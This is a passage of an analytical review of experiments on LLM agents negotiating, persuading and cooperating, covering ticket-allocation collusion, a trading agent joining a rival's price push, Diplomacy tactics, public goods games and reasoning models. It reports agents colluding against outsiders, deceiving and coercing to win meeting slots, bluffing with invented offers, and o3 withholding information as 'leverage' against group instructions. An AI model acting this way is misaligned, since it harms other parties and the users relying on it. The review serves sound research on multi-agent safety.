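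Regret is the gap between the payoff reached and the best payoff available. A smaller example shows how Nakamura and colleagues calculate it. Suppose A and B collude against C, and a large penalty deters anyone from claiming a ticket that someone else has. Each ticket has the following value to the team, depending on who does it.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Ticket 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
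| A | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The best division gives ticket 1 to C, ticket 2 to A and ticket 3 to B, for a total of 26. Suppose A takes ticket 1 instead, B takes ticket 3, and they persuade C to take ticket 4. The total is 8 + 9 + 1 = 18, so the whole group's regret is 8.

An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. A and B couldn't have earned more this way, so the coalition's average regret is 0. C could have earned 4 instead of 1 by taking ticket 2, so its regret is 3. The coalition's advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the coalition's, here 3 − 0 = 3.

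This measure can miss some of the harm. If C takes ticket 2, the group's regret is still 5, because A is doing the ticket that suits C best. But C can't improve on ticket 2 while A holds ticket 1, so C's regret and the coalition's advantage are both 0, even though C earns 4 instead of 10. The advantage measures how well agents chose from the tickets that were left, while the group's regret measures how much the group lost from the overall division of tickets.

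### Collusion in words but not in actions

Nakamura and colleagues ran the ticket task with 19 models, first with one public channel and then with an added private channel between two agents picked at random. They gave the agents no reason to collude. The pair's advantage rose for 11 models, about what chance would produce. In a separate condition, they told the pair to maximise its joint reward, and the advantage rose for 15 models.

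GPT-5.4 scored the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5. The private channel alone raised the average score by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71), but it had no reliable effect on the pair's advantage. Nakamura and colleagues call the result "collusion on paper", because agents talked about colluding but often didn't act on it.

The rise in the score may not always reflect a plan to collude. In one example from the condition without instructions, an agent privately suggests avoiding duplicate work, which is what the team needs. A judge may find such a message more suspicious in a private channel than in a public one. The judge's scores roughly matched those of three people who read 36 of the conversations, but people may also be more suspicious of private messages. The second channel also gave the pair more room to talk, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect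 of privacy.

Some agents tried to collude and failed. Kimi-K2 agents instructed to collude gained little, even when they could choose their tickets first, and they didn't take the better tickets available. GPT-4.1 Mini did gain an advantage from the private channel alone when the researchers ran it 50 times. They had picked it for this longer test because it had already shown a large effect, so they treat the result as exploratory.

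Words and actions also failed to match in the silver market. Across the 300 requests to push the price, Margolin's agent agreed in words 33 times and went along in its trades 55 times, but it did both only twice, compared with about six times expected if the two were unrelated. Under the loss wording, it agreed 20 times and went along 15 times. Under the blame wording, it agreed 7 times and went along 20 times, but never did both.

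Timing may explain part of the mismatch, since most of the trades came early and Margolin counted only direct replies to each request. Still, the mismatch makes it harder to call the trades collusion. If a rival asks an agent to sell and the agent sells without replying, it may be complying, or it may have planned to sell anyway.

### When persuasion backfired

In another set of ticket games, Nakamura and colleagues gave colluding agents three tactics for persuading the others. The first was misleading cost-benefit framing, in which an agent recommended poor tickets as if they suited the listener. The second was to claim authority, for example as the organiser. The third was to present a choice as a favour and ask for something in return.

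The researchers tested three models in three communication networks, with five runs for each combination. In the star network, one central agent connected all the others. In the complete network, every agent could talk to every other agent, and in the third network the links were random. Lower regret means the colluders chose better tickets for themselves. The table averages the reported results across all nine combinations.

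| Tactic | Colluders' average regret | Settings in which it lowered regret |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 5.1 | – |
| Misleading help | 4.6 | 5 of 9 |
| Claimed authority | 4.8 | 5 of 9 |
| Trading favours | 5.7 | 3 of 9 |

Persuasion lowered regret in only 13 of the 27 comparisons, seven of them in the star network, although Nakamura and colleagues conclude that it generally helps the coalition. The averages also come from only five runs, which makes them too uncertain to rank the tactics.

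Persuasion through authority and favours sometimes hurt the colluders, raising their regret to as much as 2.65 and 2.77 times its level without persuasion. Judging from the conversation logs, both colluders seem to have gone after the same attractive ticket and incurred the penalty for duplicates. Persuading outsiders to stay away from a ticket doesn't help if the colluders haven't decided which of them will take it.

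### Wording or incentive

The three studies show that wording can change an agent's choice when the payoffs stay the same. The neutral and unfair offers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same channel, and UBS's loss wording didn't change the market's rules. In Margolin's simulation, joining UBS in January earned about as much as refusing, so actual profit doesn't explain why agents joined.

Incentives also matter, at least when the prompt states them. GPT-4.1 mostly stopped accepting the hints when it was no longer told to maximise its score, and threats of penalties reduced acceptance among the small models that had ignored the ethical concerns. In the ticket task, telling the pair to maximise its joint reward had a much larger effect than giving it a private channel. Stronger language didn't add to this effect. Kimi-K2 pairs gained a larger advantage when simply told to maximise their reward than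 when urged to deceive and manipulate others.

The two causes are hard to separate because an agent learns its incentives from words. Removing the instruction to maximise points changes the agent's goal without changing the score it would get, and UBS's loss message includes a claim about money. None of the studies varies the real payoff and its description independently. In Liar's Bar, for example, researchers could make the secret tool either raise or lower the pair's score, tell agents which, and describe each version both as unfair and in neutral terms. If agents accepted the neutral offer just as often when the tool would lower their score, incentives would explain little of their choice.

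## Analyses of what agents say to persuade each other

In the experiments with secret tools and silver trades, the experimenters wrote the wording, so they knew how the versions differed. When agents write their own arguments, researchers must first sort thousands of messages by tactic. They can then look for tactics that correlate with success and test whether those tactics cause it.

### Coding one message

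A coding scheme lists and defines tactics, and a coder marks each one as present or absent in a message. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) uses eight tactics adapted from earlier research on the game. A coder might, for example, have to mark this message from France to Germany: "We've both kept our word since 1901, and allies who keep their word should share the gains fairly. Support my army into Belgium and I'll stay out of Holland, so you'll gain a supply centre too."

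| Tactic | What counts | Present in France's message? |
|---|---|---|
| Game move | A plan or request about the sender's or receiver's moves | Yes |
| Reasoning | A reason for a move, or a guess about later moves | Yes ("so you'll gain a supply centre too") |
| Rapport | "You and me" talk that builds trust | Yes ("We've both kept our word") |
| Personal thoughts | The sender's opinions or feelings | Debatable ("should share the gains fairly") |
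| Reassurance | Support for the receiver's confidence in its position | Debatable ("I'll stay out of Holland") |
| Compliment | Praise or a greeting | No |
| Apology | Regret about a past move | No |
| Sharing information | News about other players | No |

The first sentence of the message appeals to shared values, and the second uses cost-benefit framing. The scheme labels them as rapport and reasoning, but it would also label a chat about the weekend as rapport and "England's fleet is far away" as reasoning. Its labels therefore can't show how often players use either kind of argument. The legal themes in *NomicLaw* have the same problem.

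### Checking the labels

Coders will disagree about debatable cases, so researchers measure how often they agree. Suppose two coders look for apologies in 100 messages. Both find one in the same 2 messages, each finds one in 2 others where the other coder doesn't, and both find none in the remaining 94. They agree on 96% of the messages, but apologies are so rare that two coders who almost always said "no" would agree about as often.

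Statisticians correct for this by estimating how much agreement chance would produce:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

The common kappa statistic estimates chance agreement from how often the coders use each label. Each coder said "yes" 4% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.04² + 0.96², or about 92%, and kappa is only 0.48. Gwet's AC1, which Li and colleagues prefer for rare tactics, estimates chance agreement as 2 × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 8%, and gives 0.96. The coders rarely disagreed, despite the low kappa, but they agreed on only two of the six messages in which either found an apology, which the near-perfect AC1 does not reflect.

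Three of the researchers labelled 128 messages from people's games, and their agreement averaged 0.68 (AC1). They then tested three small language models as labellers, each with four prompts, and chose Qwen3-8B with a prompt containing instructions and examples. Its labels matched the researchers' labels better than paid crowd workers' labels did. Its agreement would be somewhat lower on new messages, because the researchers chose it as the best of twelve combinations of model and prompt using the same 128 messages.

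Li and colleagues also used this labeller on messages written by models, though they had checked it only on messages written by people. In one of the paper's examples, a model praises its alliance and proposes to keep working together, but the labeller marks the message as an apology.

### Tactics in *Diplomacy*

Li and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to label the messages in 4,000 games that people had played online, then compared each player's tactics with the change in that player's supply centres over the year. All eight tactics correlated with gains, from 0.13 for personal thoughts to 0.24 for game moves, so even talk about moves accounted for about 6% of the variation.

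Players who wrote more also used more of every tactic, so Li and colleagues ran a second analysis that controlled for message length. Talk about moves still had the strongest association with gains (a coefficient of 0.54). Rapport came next, at 0.41 in the results table but 0.51 in the text. Compliments and apologies had almost no association. Reassurance (−0.25), reasoning (−0.18) and sharing information (−0.15) were associated with smaller gains or with losses.

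Li and colleagues' coefficients don't support their conclusion that appeals to logic and credibility were the most effective and that players were sceptical of emotional appeals. Reasoning, the only tactic they classify as logic, has a negative coefficient. Rapport, which they classify as emotional, came second.

Tactics were also only modest predictors of who would gain centres. Predictive models based on tactics and message length were right about 61% of the time. Li and colleagues compare this with 50%, but the precision and recall they report imply that players gained centres in only about 46% of cases, so always predicting "no gain" would have been right about 54% of the time.

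Across whole games, Li and colleagues compared the eventual winner with a randomly chosen loser when both held the same number of centres. With five centres, for example, winners used about 20 tactics and losers about 12.5. These counts combine all eight tactics, so they don't show which ones are associated with winning. The difference may be mostly because winners talk more.

### How people and models differ

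Li and colleagues compared models with people by having three open models write the next reply in 1,000 situations from the same games. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to people's mix of tactics. A small Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 differed most, especially in how often it discussed moves and shared information about other players. All three models matched people poorly on reassurance and personal thoughts.

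In the researchers' reading of the messages, people teased each other, hedged and went back over old agreements. The models sounded more certain and expressed friendship in stock phrases such as "Let us continue to work together".

Li and colleagues then trained the models on 18,420 messages from periods in which players had gained centres. They found that the models' mix of tactics moved closer to people's, but didn't test whether the trained models played better. Copying successful players' style may not help a model that can't also copy their judgement about when to attack.

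People and models also differed in a simpler negotiation. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models each bargain over a house with a copy of itself, and compared them with people who had done the same exercise. Listening and asking empathetic questions made up 30% of people's strategies but less than 5% of any model's. GPT-4.1-nano started from an extreme price and conceded gradually 50% of the time, compared with 18% for people. The models also sometimes bluffed, with o4-mini inventing an alternative offer 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people.

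### Common stories

Appeals to shared values are based on the idea that agents cooperate more when they believe they have something in common. Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *The Power of Stories*, using groups of four Llama 3.1 agents. In each of five rounds, every agent received 10 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pool. The software multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally among the agents.

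Each token an agent puts in the pool returns only 1.5/4 = 0.375 tokens to that agent, so in a single round each agent does best by giving nothing. But if all four give everything, each ends the round with 15 tokens instead of the 10 it would have if nobody gave.

The prompt told agents that their behaviour was influenced by a bedtime story their mother had read to them every night. Eight of the stories were about cooperation. Control agents received a nonsense story, an instruction to maximise their own reward, or no instruction.

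When all four agents had the same story, they contributed more with stories about teamwork than with the nonsense stories or the selfish instruction. The ranking of the stories stayed much the same in groups of 16 and 32. It also held when one member of a group of four never contributed, although the others then gave less.

Großmann and colleagues then gave each agent a prompt chosen at random from all twelve. Agents with the selfish instruction now earned the most, and agents with some of the cooperative stories earned much less. The researchers conclude that shared stories improve collaboration, while different stories reverse the effect.

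The rules of the game could produce this reversal on their own. Every agent gets the same amount back from the pool, so agents who give less earn more than others in their group. If three agents give 10 tokens and one gives none, the three end the round with 11.25 tokens each and the fourth with 21.25. Cooperative agents would therefore earn less than selfish members of their group even if the mixture of stories changed nobody's behaviour.

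The twelve prompts used in the mixed groups also included four controls, so at least four-fifths of the groups would have had an agent without a cooperative story. To support their conclusion, Großmann and colleagues would need to test groups in which every agent has a cooperative story but the stories differ. They leave this for later work.

The agents also never exchanged messages. The story of the turnip that took a whole family to pull up was part of the agent's instructions, which it has reason to follow. A rival may gain from an appeal it makes, so these results don't show that one agent could persuade another by telling it the same story.

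### Common interests that agents overlook

An agent can also appeal to common ground by pointing out an outcome that both sides want. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents find such outcomes. Their agents negotiated job offers and supply contracts with five issues and five options per issue. The two sides had different priorities, but on one issue they always preferred the same option, as when an employer and a candidate both want the earliest start date.

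Agents from two model families reached agreement in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, but 76.6% of the deals did not include the option that both sides wanted on the common issue. A package drawn at random from those acceptable to both sides would leave it out 75.2% of the time, so the conversation seems not to have helped the agents find it.

The deals did better than random acceptable packages, losing 20.5% of the value available to the two sides together, compared with 24.1%. Dishonesty doesn't explain much of the loss. Agents instructed to describe their priorities truthfully lost 19.5%, and agents allowed to misrepresent them lost 21.6%, a difference that could be chance. People make a similar mistake in negotiations, often assuming that their interests conflict when both sides want the same thing.

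The researchers gave the transcripts to a model and asked it what one side wanted, to see what an agent could learn from the conversations. The model identified that side's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess, and recognised the common issue 36.9% of the time.

The model was then told that it was an outsider with its own stake in such deals, and only that stake was varied. It identified the top priority of the side it was judging 66.6% of the time when its own priorities matched that side's, but only 51.6% of the time when they were opposite. The transcript was identical, so the model must have been projecting some of its own priorities onto that side. Rewriting that side's messages in an assertive or an accommodating tone made a difference of only 5.3 points.

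Shared interests differ from shared principles, but an agent that overlooks an option both sides want is likely to have trouble arguing from common ground. It may also claim common ground when it has only assumed that the other side is like itself.

### Knowing a partner's priorities without trading on them

In *Mind or Message?*, deals lost almost as much value in the half of negotiations with the more accurate guesses about the other side (20.0%) as in the other half (21.3%). *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether better knowledge of the other side reduces this loss, by telling some agents what the other side wanted.

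Cosentino and colleagues had agents negotiate the sale of a car. A deal covered ten terms, including the price, model, warranty and delivery date, and each side had its own random priorities. The researchers gave neither agent, one agent or both a ranked summary of the other side's priorities, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. The scores below run from 0, where an agent would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal.

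| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

Knowing the other side's priorities didn't help the agent that knew them. When only the seller had this information, the buyer did clearly better and the seller did worse, though the seller's loss could be due to chance.

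Informed buyers' private reasoning reflected the information they were given. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of the priorities they attributed to the seller were correct, though this is less impressive given that their prompt listed those priorities. Uninformed agents also did better than chance, so the agents could work out some of the other side's priorities from the conversation.

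The sellers tended to give the buyer the term it wanted without asking for anything in return. Cost-benefit framing, which ties a concession to a condition, can leave both sides better off. For example, a seller that knows its buyer wants an extended warranty could write, "I'll include the warranty if you pay $1,000 more. It's worth more than that to you." When a seller gave way on the car's model or interior, the final price was on average within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way. On turns when an agent moved towards what it thought the other side wanted, it typically gained little or nothing on its own priorities.

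The final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues take this as a sign of anchoring, in which later numbers end up closer to the first because of its influence. But the agents chose their own opening prices, so assigning these prices at random would be a stronger test.

Cosentino and colleagues also had agents write down what they would give and what they would ask for before each offer. The deals came no closer to the best available trades, and the share of informed negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, though this increase could be due to chance. The agents wrote sensible trades, but in at least one negotiation the two sides' trades conflicted.

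### Persuading another agent to move a meeting

Agents in the car sale could argue however they liked, but in one experiment in *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) told an agent which kind of influence to use. Two agents arranged a meeting for their users, and one of them tried to get its own user's preferred slot. This agent scored 1 for the preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an inconvenient one or no deal. Six models took this role and three took the other, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both, and each pair of models ran 100 times per instruction.

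The agent won its preferred slot in 2.7% of runs when instructed to negotiate fairly and in 36.3% when instructed to persuade. However, 34.9% of the runs with the persuasion instruction ended without a deal, and the agent's average score barely changed. A compromise earns half a point, so getting the preferred slot in a third of runs and nothing in another third is no better than reliably settling for an acceptable slot.

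Most of the failures came when the listener was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which offered a compromise that the persuader turned down. Persuasion lowered the score in five of the six pairs with Sonnet as the listener and raised it in seven of the other twelve pairs.

Deception worked better than coercion. It won the preferred slot in 69.7% of runs, left 13.4% without a deal, and raised the average score by nearly 0.3. Coercion won the slot in 53.5% of runs, but 44.7% ended without a deal. Those negotiations had a limit of eight turns instead of twelve, which may have cut some of them short.

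The persuasive arguments may not have caused all the wins. Agents told to persuade also turned down compromises, so the instruction seems to have made them more stubborn, and an agent that refuses every other slot will sometimes get the one it wants without a good argument. Smith and colleagues could separate the effects of argument and stubbornness by adding agents that hold out for their preferred slot without giving reasons.

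### How much the listener decides

Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, measured how much of an outcome depends on the speaker and how much on the listener. One agent, the holder, had $100 and instructions to keep as much as possible. The other, the requester, tried to raise money for a cause. Fifteen models all played each other in both roles over 1,049 games.

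Which model held the money explained 47% of the variation in how much changed hands, and which model requested it explained 2%. Much of this gap came from five extreme models. Three gave away almost nothing when they held the money, and two that the researchers had trained to persuade gave it away unusually easily. Without these five, the figures were 22% and 4%.

Requesters differed in skill despite these percentages. The best requester raised on average about 25 percentage points more of the endowment than the worst, while the corresponding gap between holders was about 84 points. The percentages also depend on which models were in the pool, and all the requesters had similar prompts. A more varied set of requesters could have made the requester matter more.

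Sadab and colleagues therefore changed the messages. They told requesters to appeal for one identifiable person in half the games and for a group in crisis in the other half. The instruction clearly changed what requesters wrote, since they named a person in 80% of messages when appealing for an individual and in 44% when appealing for a group. But they raised 19.8% of the money for individuals and 22.0% for groups, and the researchers could rule out all but a small effect. This is good evidence that this change of wording made little difference, though both versions appealed to sympathy.

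Holders that refused the first request tended to lose less in the end. Training could change how much a holder gave away. Sadab and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on successful requests and another on refusals, then had them play each other and the untrained model.

| | Untrained holder gave away | Trained holder gave away |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained requester | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained requester | 99.0% | 2.1% |

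The untrained holder gave away so much that a better requester had little left to win. Against other holders, training raised the requester's takings from 43.6% to 68.0%, so skill in asking matters when the holder can be persuaded but doesn't give in easily. The instruction to keep the money may also have exaggerated the holder's role, since some models may follow it more strictly than others.

### When a tactic only marks the stronger side

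A tactic can be correlated with winning without causing it. Suppose a strong model wins 70% of its games and builds rapport in 80% of them, while a weak model wins 30% and builds rapport in 20%. Suppose also that rapport doesn't affect either model's chance of winning. If both play the same number of games, their combined win rate is 62% when they build rapport and 38% when they don't, because most of the rapport comes from the strong model.

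Data from *Receiver Decides* allow a rough test of how closely the requesters' messages were related to outcomes. Sadab and colleagues measured seven features of the messages, including urgency, gratitude, length and explicit requests for money. These features alone explained 14% of the variation in outcomes, but they added only 3.6 percentage points once the researchers accounted for which models were playing. About three-quarters of the variation that the features explained alone could therefore also be explained by which models were playing.

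The overlap can't come mainly from stronger requesters, because the requester's identity explained only about 2% of the variation. The features seem mostly to indicate a holder who is easier to persuade. A requester has more reason to express gratitude after a holder has given it something, and games in which the holder gives money last longer and include more requests. Sadab and colleagues point out that even the remaining 3.6% probably includes some of this reverse effect.

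The *Diplomacy* results could have the same problem. A skilled player may talk more about moves because it has better plans, and a player whose neighbours are already friendly has more joint moves to discuss. Li and colleagues controlled for how much players wrote, but not for who they were or how much their neighbours already trusted them. Comparing a player's good and bad years would control for skill but not for trust.

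Experiments that assign the wording are better evidence, and their results are mixed. The persuasion tactics in *COLOSSEUM* helped the colluders in fewer than half of the comparisons, while a message about losses made Margolin's silver trader more likely to go along with a rival. None of these experiments compared a shared-value appeal with cost-benefit framing while keeping the offer the same, so they can't show which persuades agents better.

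Shah and colleagues also ran the house sale with the parties exchanging only prices, which is a cruder test of whether talk matters. For each of the four models, the typical sale price was within $500 of the price reached in conversation. People settled at $230,000 with or without conversation. Talk mattered far more in *Cooperate to Compete*, where agents that couldn't negotiate won much less often. This may be because players there had to arrange help from each other, while the house buyer and seller only had to agree on a price.

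## Comparisons of reasoning and non-reasoning models

In *NomicLaw*, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 won the most rounds, but Llama2, an old non-reasoning model, came second. The effect of reasoning is clearer in tests that switch it on and off in a single model.

### Five parties that almost never agreed

Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, ran such a test on negotiations over regulation. Five agents take part, one of them a public authority. In the first scenario, the authority wants to limit banks' trading on their own account and negotiates with two banks, a trade association and a public-interest group. The second scenario is the same, except that the industry presents a united front. In the third, the parties negotiate over who loses power first in an electricity emergency.

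A negotiation lasts at most 15 turns, so each agent acts about three times. On its turn, an agent reads its private goals, the scenario and the last five turns, then chooses to support, oppose, concede, make a counter-proposal or leave. If the parties don't settle, the authority decides.

A fixed rule classifies how each negotiation ends, based on its last ten turns. A compromise requires at least three concessions from at least two agents. A consensus requires at least eight turns of support or concession, and every agent's latest move must be one of the two. Anything else counts as no agreement, even if the agents' proposals have become similar.

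Andric used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2, and GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode. In some runs, agents kept private notes under five headings: their own concessions, the others' concessions, the current state, their view of their opponents, and the open issues. They rewrote these notes every turn.

| Condition | Runs that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| No reasoning, no notes | 1 of 180 |
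| Reasoning, no notes | 0 of 135 |
| No reasoning, structured notes | 141 of 180 |

Without notes, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement, and neither reasoning nor a united industry made a difference. With notes, most runs ended in agreement, though only 25 of GPT-5.2's 45 runs did.

Several further tests help explain why the notes worked. Agents never agreed when they had a higher output limit but no notes (90 runs), when they could think privately in any form (15 runs), or when they kept notes under other headings (60 runs). When Andric gave agents a ready-made summary of who had softened and how many turns were left, they made a counter-proposal on every turn and never agreed.

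Andric concludes that agents have to write the notes themselves. But the ready-made summary left out the open issues and any view of the opponents, so a fuller one might have worked. Most of these tests also used only Gemini in the first scenario.

Reasoning did not cancel the effect of the notes. DeepSeek agreed in 12 of 15 runs of the first scenario with both reasoning and notes, compared with 14 of 15 with notes alone.

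### More varied moves, same ending

Reasoning changed how some negotiations went. In the electricity scenario, DeepSeek agents with reasoning used a wide mix of moves, and all 15 runs followed different paths. In 14 of them, at least one agent opposed or countered early on and later conceded or gave support. But every run ended with at least one agent still rejecting another party's core demand, most often the utilities' demand to recover their costs.

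GPT-5.2 agents with reasoning, by contrast, made a counter-proposal on every turn of all 45 runs. Gemini agents varied their moves slightly more when Andric raised their reasoning effort from minimal to medium, but they still never agreed. At high effort, so many of their replies broke the required format that Andric excluded those runs from claims about behaviour.

The absence of agreements in the reasoning runs also depends slightly on the output limit. DeepSeek's reasoning runs had a tighter limit than the others, and when Andric raised it, 2 of 45 ended in agreement.

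Andric is mainly concerned about people who use agents to simulate human negotiators. Someone who checked only whether the agents made varied moves and concessions would approve the DeepSeek agents, although their negotiations always ended the same way. In real US negotiations of this kind, the parties reach full consensus about a third of the time. Gemini and DeepSeek agents with notes almost always compromised, which wasn't realistic either.

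### Why holding out might be rational

The agents may have had a good reason not to concede. They face no penalty for failing to agree, and every prompt says that the authority will decide unresolved issues "based on positions taken". If they expect the authority to choose the midpoint of their final positions, each side does better by holding out, whatever the other does. For example, if a bank wants a trading limit of 10 and a public-interest group wants 0, the limit will be 5 if both hold out, but 3 if the bank concedes to 6 and the group doesn't move.

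Andric offers three replies. Simple scripted agents that became more likely to concede as time ran out agreed in 14 of 15 runs. DeepSeek agents with reasoning explored and softened, which doesn't look like a plan to hold out. The same models agreed under the same deadline when they kept notes.

The first reply shows that the rules allow agreement, but not that conceding benefits an agent, since these scripts were written to concede. Other scripts never agreed. One always made counter-proposals, and another almost never conceded until someone else had. The third reply is stronger, because notes about the negotiation shouldn't change a choice based only on the deadline. Mentioning concessions in the headings could have nudged agents to concede, but agents still compromised in all ten runs when Andric removed that vocabulary.

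The question remains open because the game has no scores, so nobody can calculate what a party loses by conceding. An experimenter could answer it by giving each party a payoff for every possible ruling and telling the agents how the authority decides.

### Better scores at a higher price

Reasoning helped much more in a study with scored games. Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Thought*, had pairs of agents on the same model play three games in English, German and Italian:

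- In Deal or No Deal, the agents divide a set of items that each values differently. After at most five turns of talk, each secretly submits a claim, and both get nothing if the claims conflict.
- In Clean Up, each agent sees only its own grid of objects, and the two must make their grids match.
- In Air Balloon Survival, the agents agree on which items to keep on a sinking balloon without exceeding a weight limit.

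The score, out of 100, combines how often the agents finished a game within the rules with how good the result was.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4 | 90.5 |
| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 10.8 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3 80B* | 19.0 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B* | 35.7 | 15.1 |

(* These rows compare separately trained versions of a model.)

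Reasoning raised GPT-5's score by 31.4 points, or about half of its score without reasoning, though Hakimov and colleagues give the improvement as 31.4%. The games cost almost four times as much with reasoning on. GPT-5-mini improved nearly as much and was the most cost-efficient of the commercial models.

The Llama result is a reason to be careful when comparing separately trained versions. Llama's reasoning version was trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and Hakimov and colleagues suggest that this may explain the fall. In the version published in 2026, they describe the study as a test of reasoning training, which fits these two pairs better than calling it a test of switching reasoning on or off.

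GPT-5 and Claude 4 also gained most in different games. Averaged over the three languages, GPT-5 gained 55 points in Deal or No Deal and 15 in the balloon game, while Claude 4 gained 8 and 56. If reasoning improved one general bargaining skill, both models would probably gain most in the same game. Some of the gain may come from following the rules. An agent that breaks the format can score 0 however well it bargains, and Qwen3 without reasoning scored 0 in the English balloon game.

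Deal or No Deal rewards a high joint total or a deal that wastes nothing, and the balloon game favours balanced results. None of the scores measures how well one agent does at the other's expense. The study is therefore good evidence that reasoning helps two agents solve a shared problem, but it gives little evidence about whether reasoning makes an agent tougher or more likely to collude.

Anyone who monitors the models' private reasoning also has the practical problem that it may not be in the same language as their messages. When playing in German or Italian, the open models wrote their messages in the right language but almost always reasoned privately in English. Claude 4 used the language of the game for about 84% of its private reasoning.

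### Reasoning models that gave less to the group

The claim that reasoning makes agents selfish comes mainly from comparisons of separate models. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents on the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. The rules resemble those of the shared-pool game with the bedtime stories, but each agent receives 20 tokens per round and the software multiplies the pool by 1.6. In a group of n agents, one that contributes c earns

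(20 − c) + 1.6 × (total contributions)/n.

As in that game, an agent earns most in a single round by giving nothing.

Before contributing, each agent joins either a group that allows sanctions or one that doesn't. Members of the sanctioning group have another 20 tokens, which they can keep or spend on each other. One token buys either a reward of 1 token for another member or a punishment that costs that member 3. Each agent ends a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes anyone, or with 40 if nobody contributes.

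A free rider here is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer. The table gives averages over five runs, except for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which ran only once.

| Model | Average contribution | Free riders | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-reasoning** | | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
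| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| **Reasoning** | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Every non-reasoning model contributed more on average than every reasoning model. But all the reasoning models came from OpenAI's o series, so the gap could be due to OpenAI's training instead of reasoning. In a supply-chain bargaining game, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that differences between providers affected how agents split the gains about as much as capability differences among one provider's models.

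The three o3-mini rows come closest to isolating the effect of reasoning, and average contributions in them rose with reasoning effort. This is weak evidence against the idea that more reasoning means less cooperation, because the high-effort figure comes from a single run.

The high-effort agents still earned the least. Under the payoff rule, agents that contribute 12.6 tokens on average should earn about 47.5 each without punishment, but these agents earned 37. Punishments probably account for most of the difference, because each one destroys 4 tokens in total. The high-effort agents gave 0.88 punishments for every reward, the highest ratio of any model. People in the experiment that inspired this one gave 1.66 punishments for every reward and still contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

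GPT-4o also classified the reasons agents gave for their decisions. Models whose cooperation grew over time used cooperative arguments 63 percentage points more often than o1-mini, whose cooperation collapsed. O1-mini more often mentioned the Nash equilibrium or the benefits of free-riding. The agents couldn't send each other messages, so they gave these reasons to the experimenters. The software also changed the agents' labels every round, so they couldn't form alliances with particular partners.

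### Bargaining over free information

In the public goods game, an agent can earn more by free-riding. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes that incentive. Ten agents running the same model complete tasks over 20 rounds, and each task requires four pieces of information that other agents may hold. An agent keeps its own copy of any piece it sends, and sending carries no penalty. Every agent's prompt includes instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue.

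A script that always asked for what it needed, sent what others requested and submitted finished work completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 (65%), o3-mini (50%), DeepSeek-R1 (46%), GPT-5-mini (39%) and o3 (17%).

In their private notes, o3 and GPT-5-mini began to treat the information as something to trade. One o3 agent called a piece of it "a great bargaining chip". Words such as "leverage" and "trade" appeared 27 times per 1,000 words in o3's notes and 14 times in GPT-5-mini's, compared with about 1 in Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 2 in Claude Sonnet 4's. In 39% of its notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

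This is cost-benefit framing in a setting where agents lose nothing by helping. Reasoning alone can't explain it, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers and was the best cooperator. The study doesn't test the same model with and without reasoning. Its one clearly non-reasoning model, GPT-4.1-mini, did worst, with 6%, but it handled the tasks badly even when it received everything it asked for.

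Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange to test whether the models were unwilling or unable to cooperate. When software answered every request, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini completed more than 90% as many tasks as the script, so they could do the work. When software made the requests and the agents decided whether to answer, all three completed less than 20%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withhold information.

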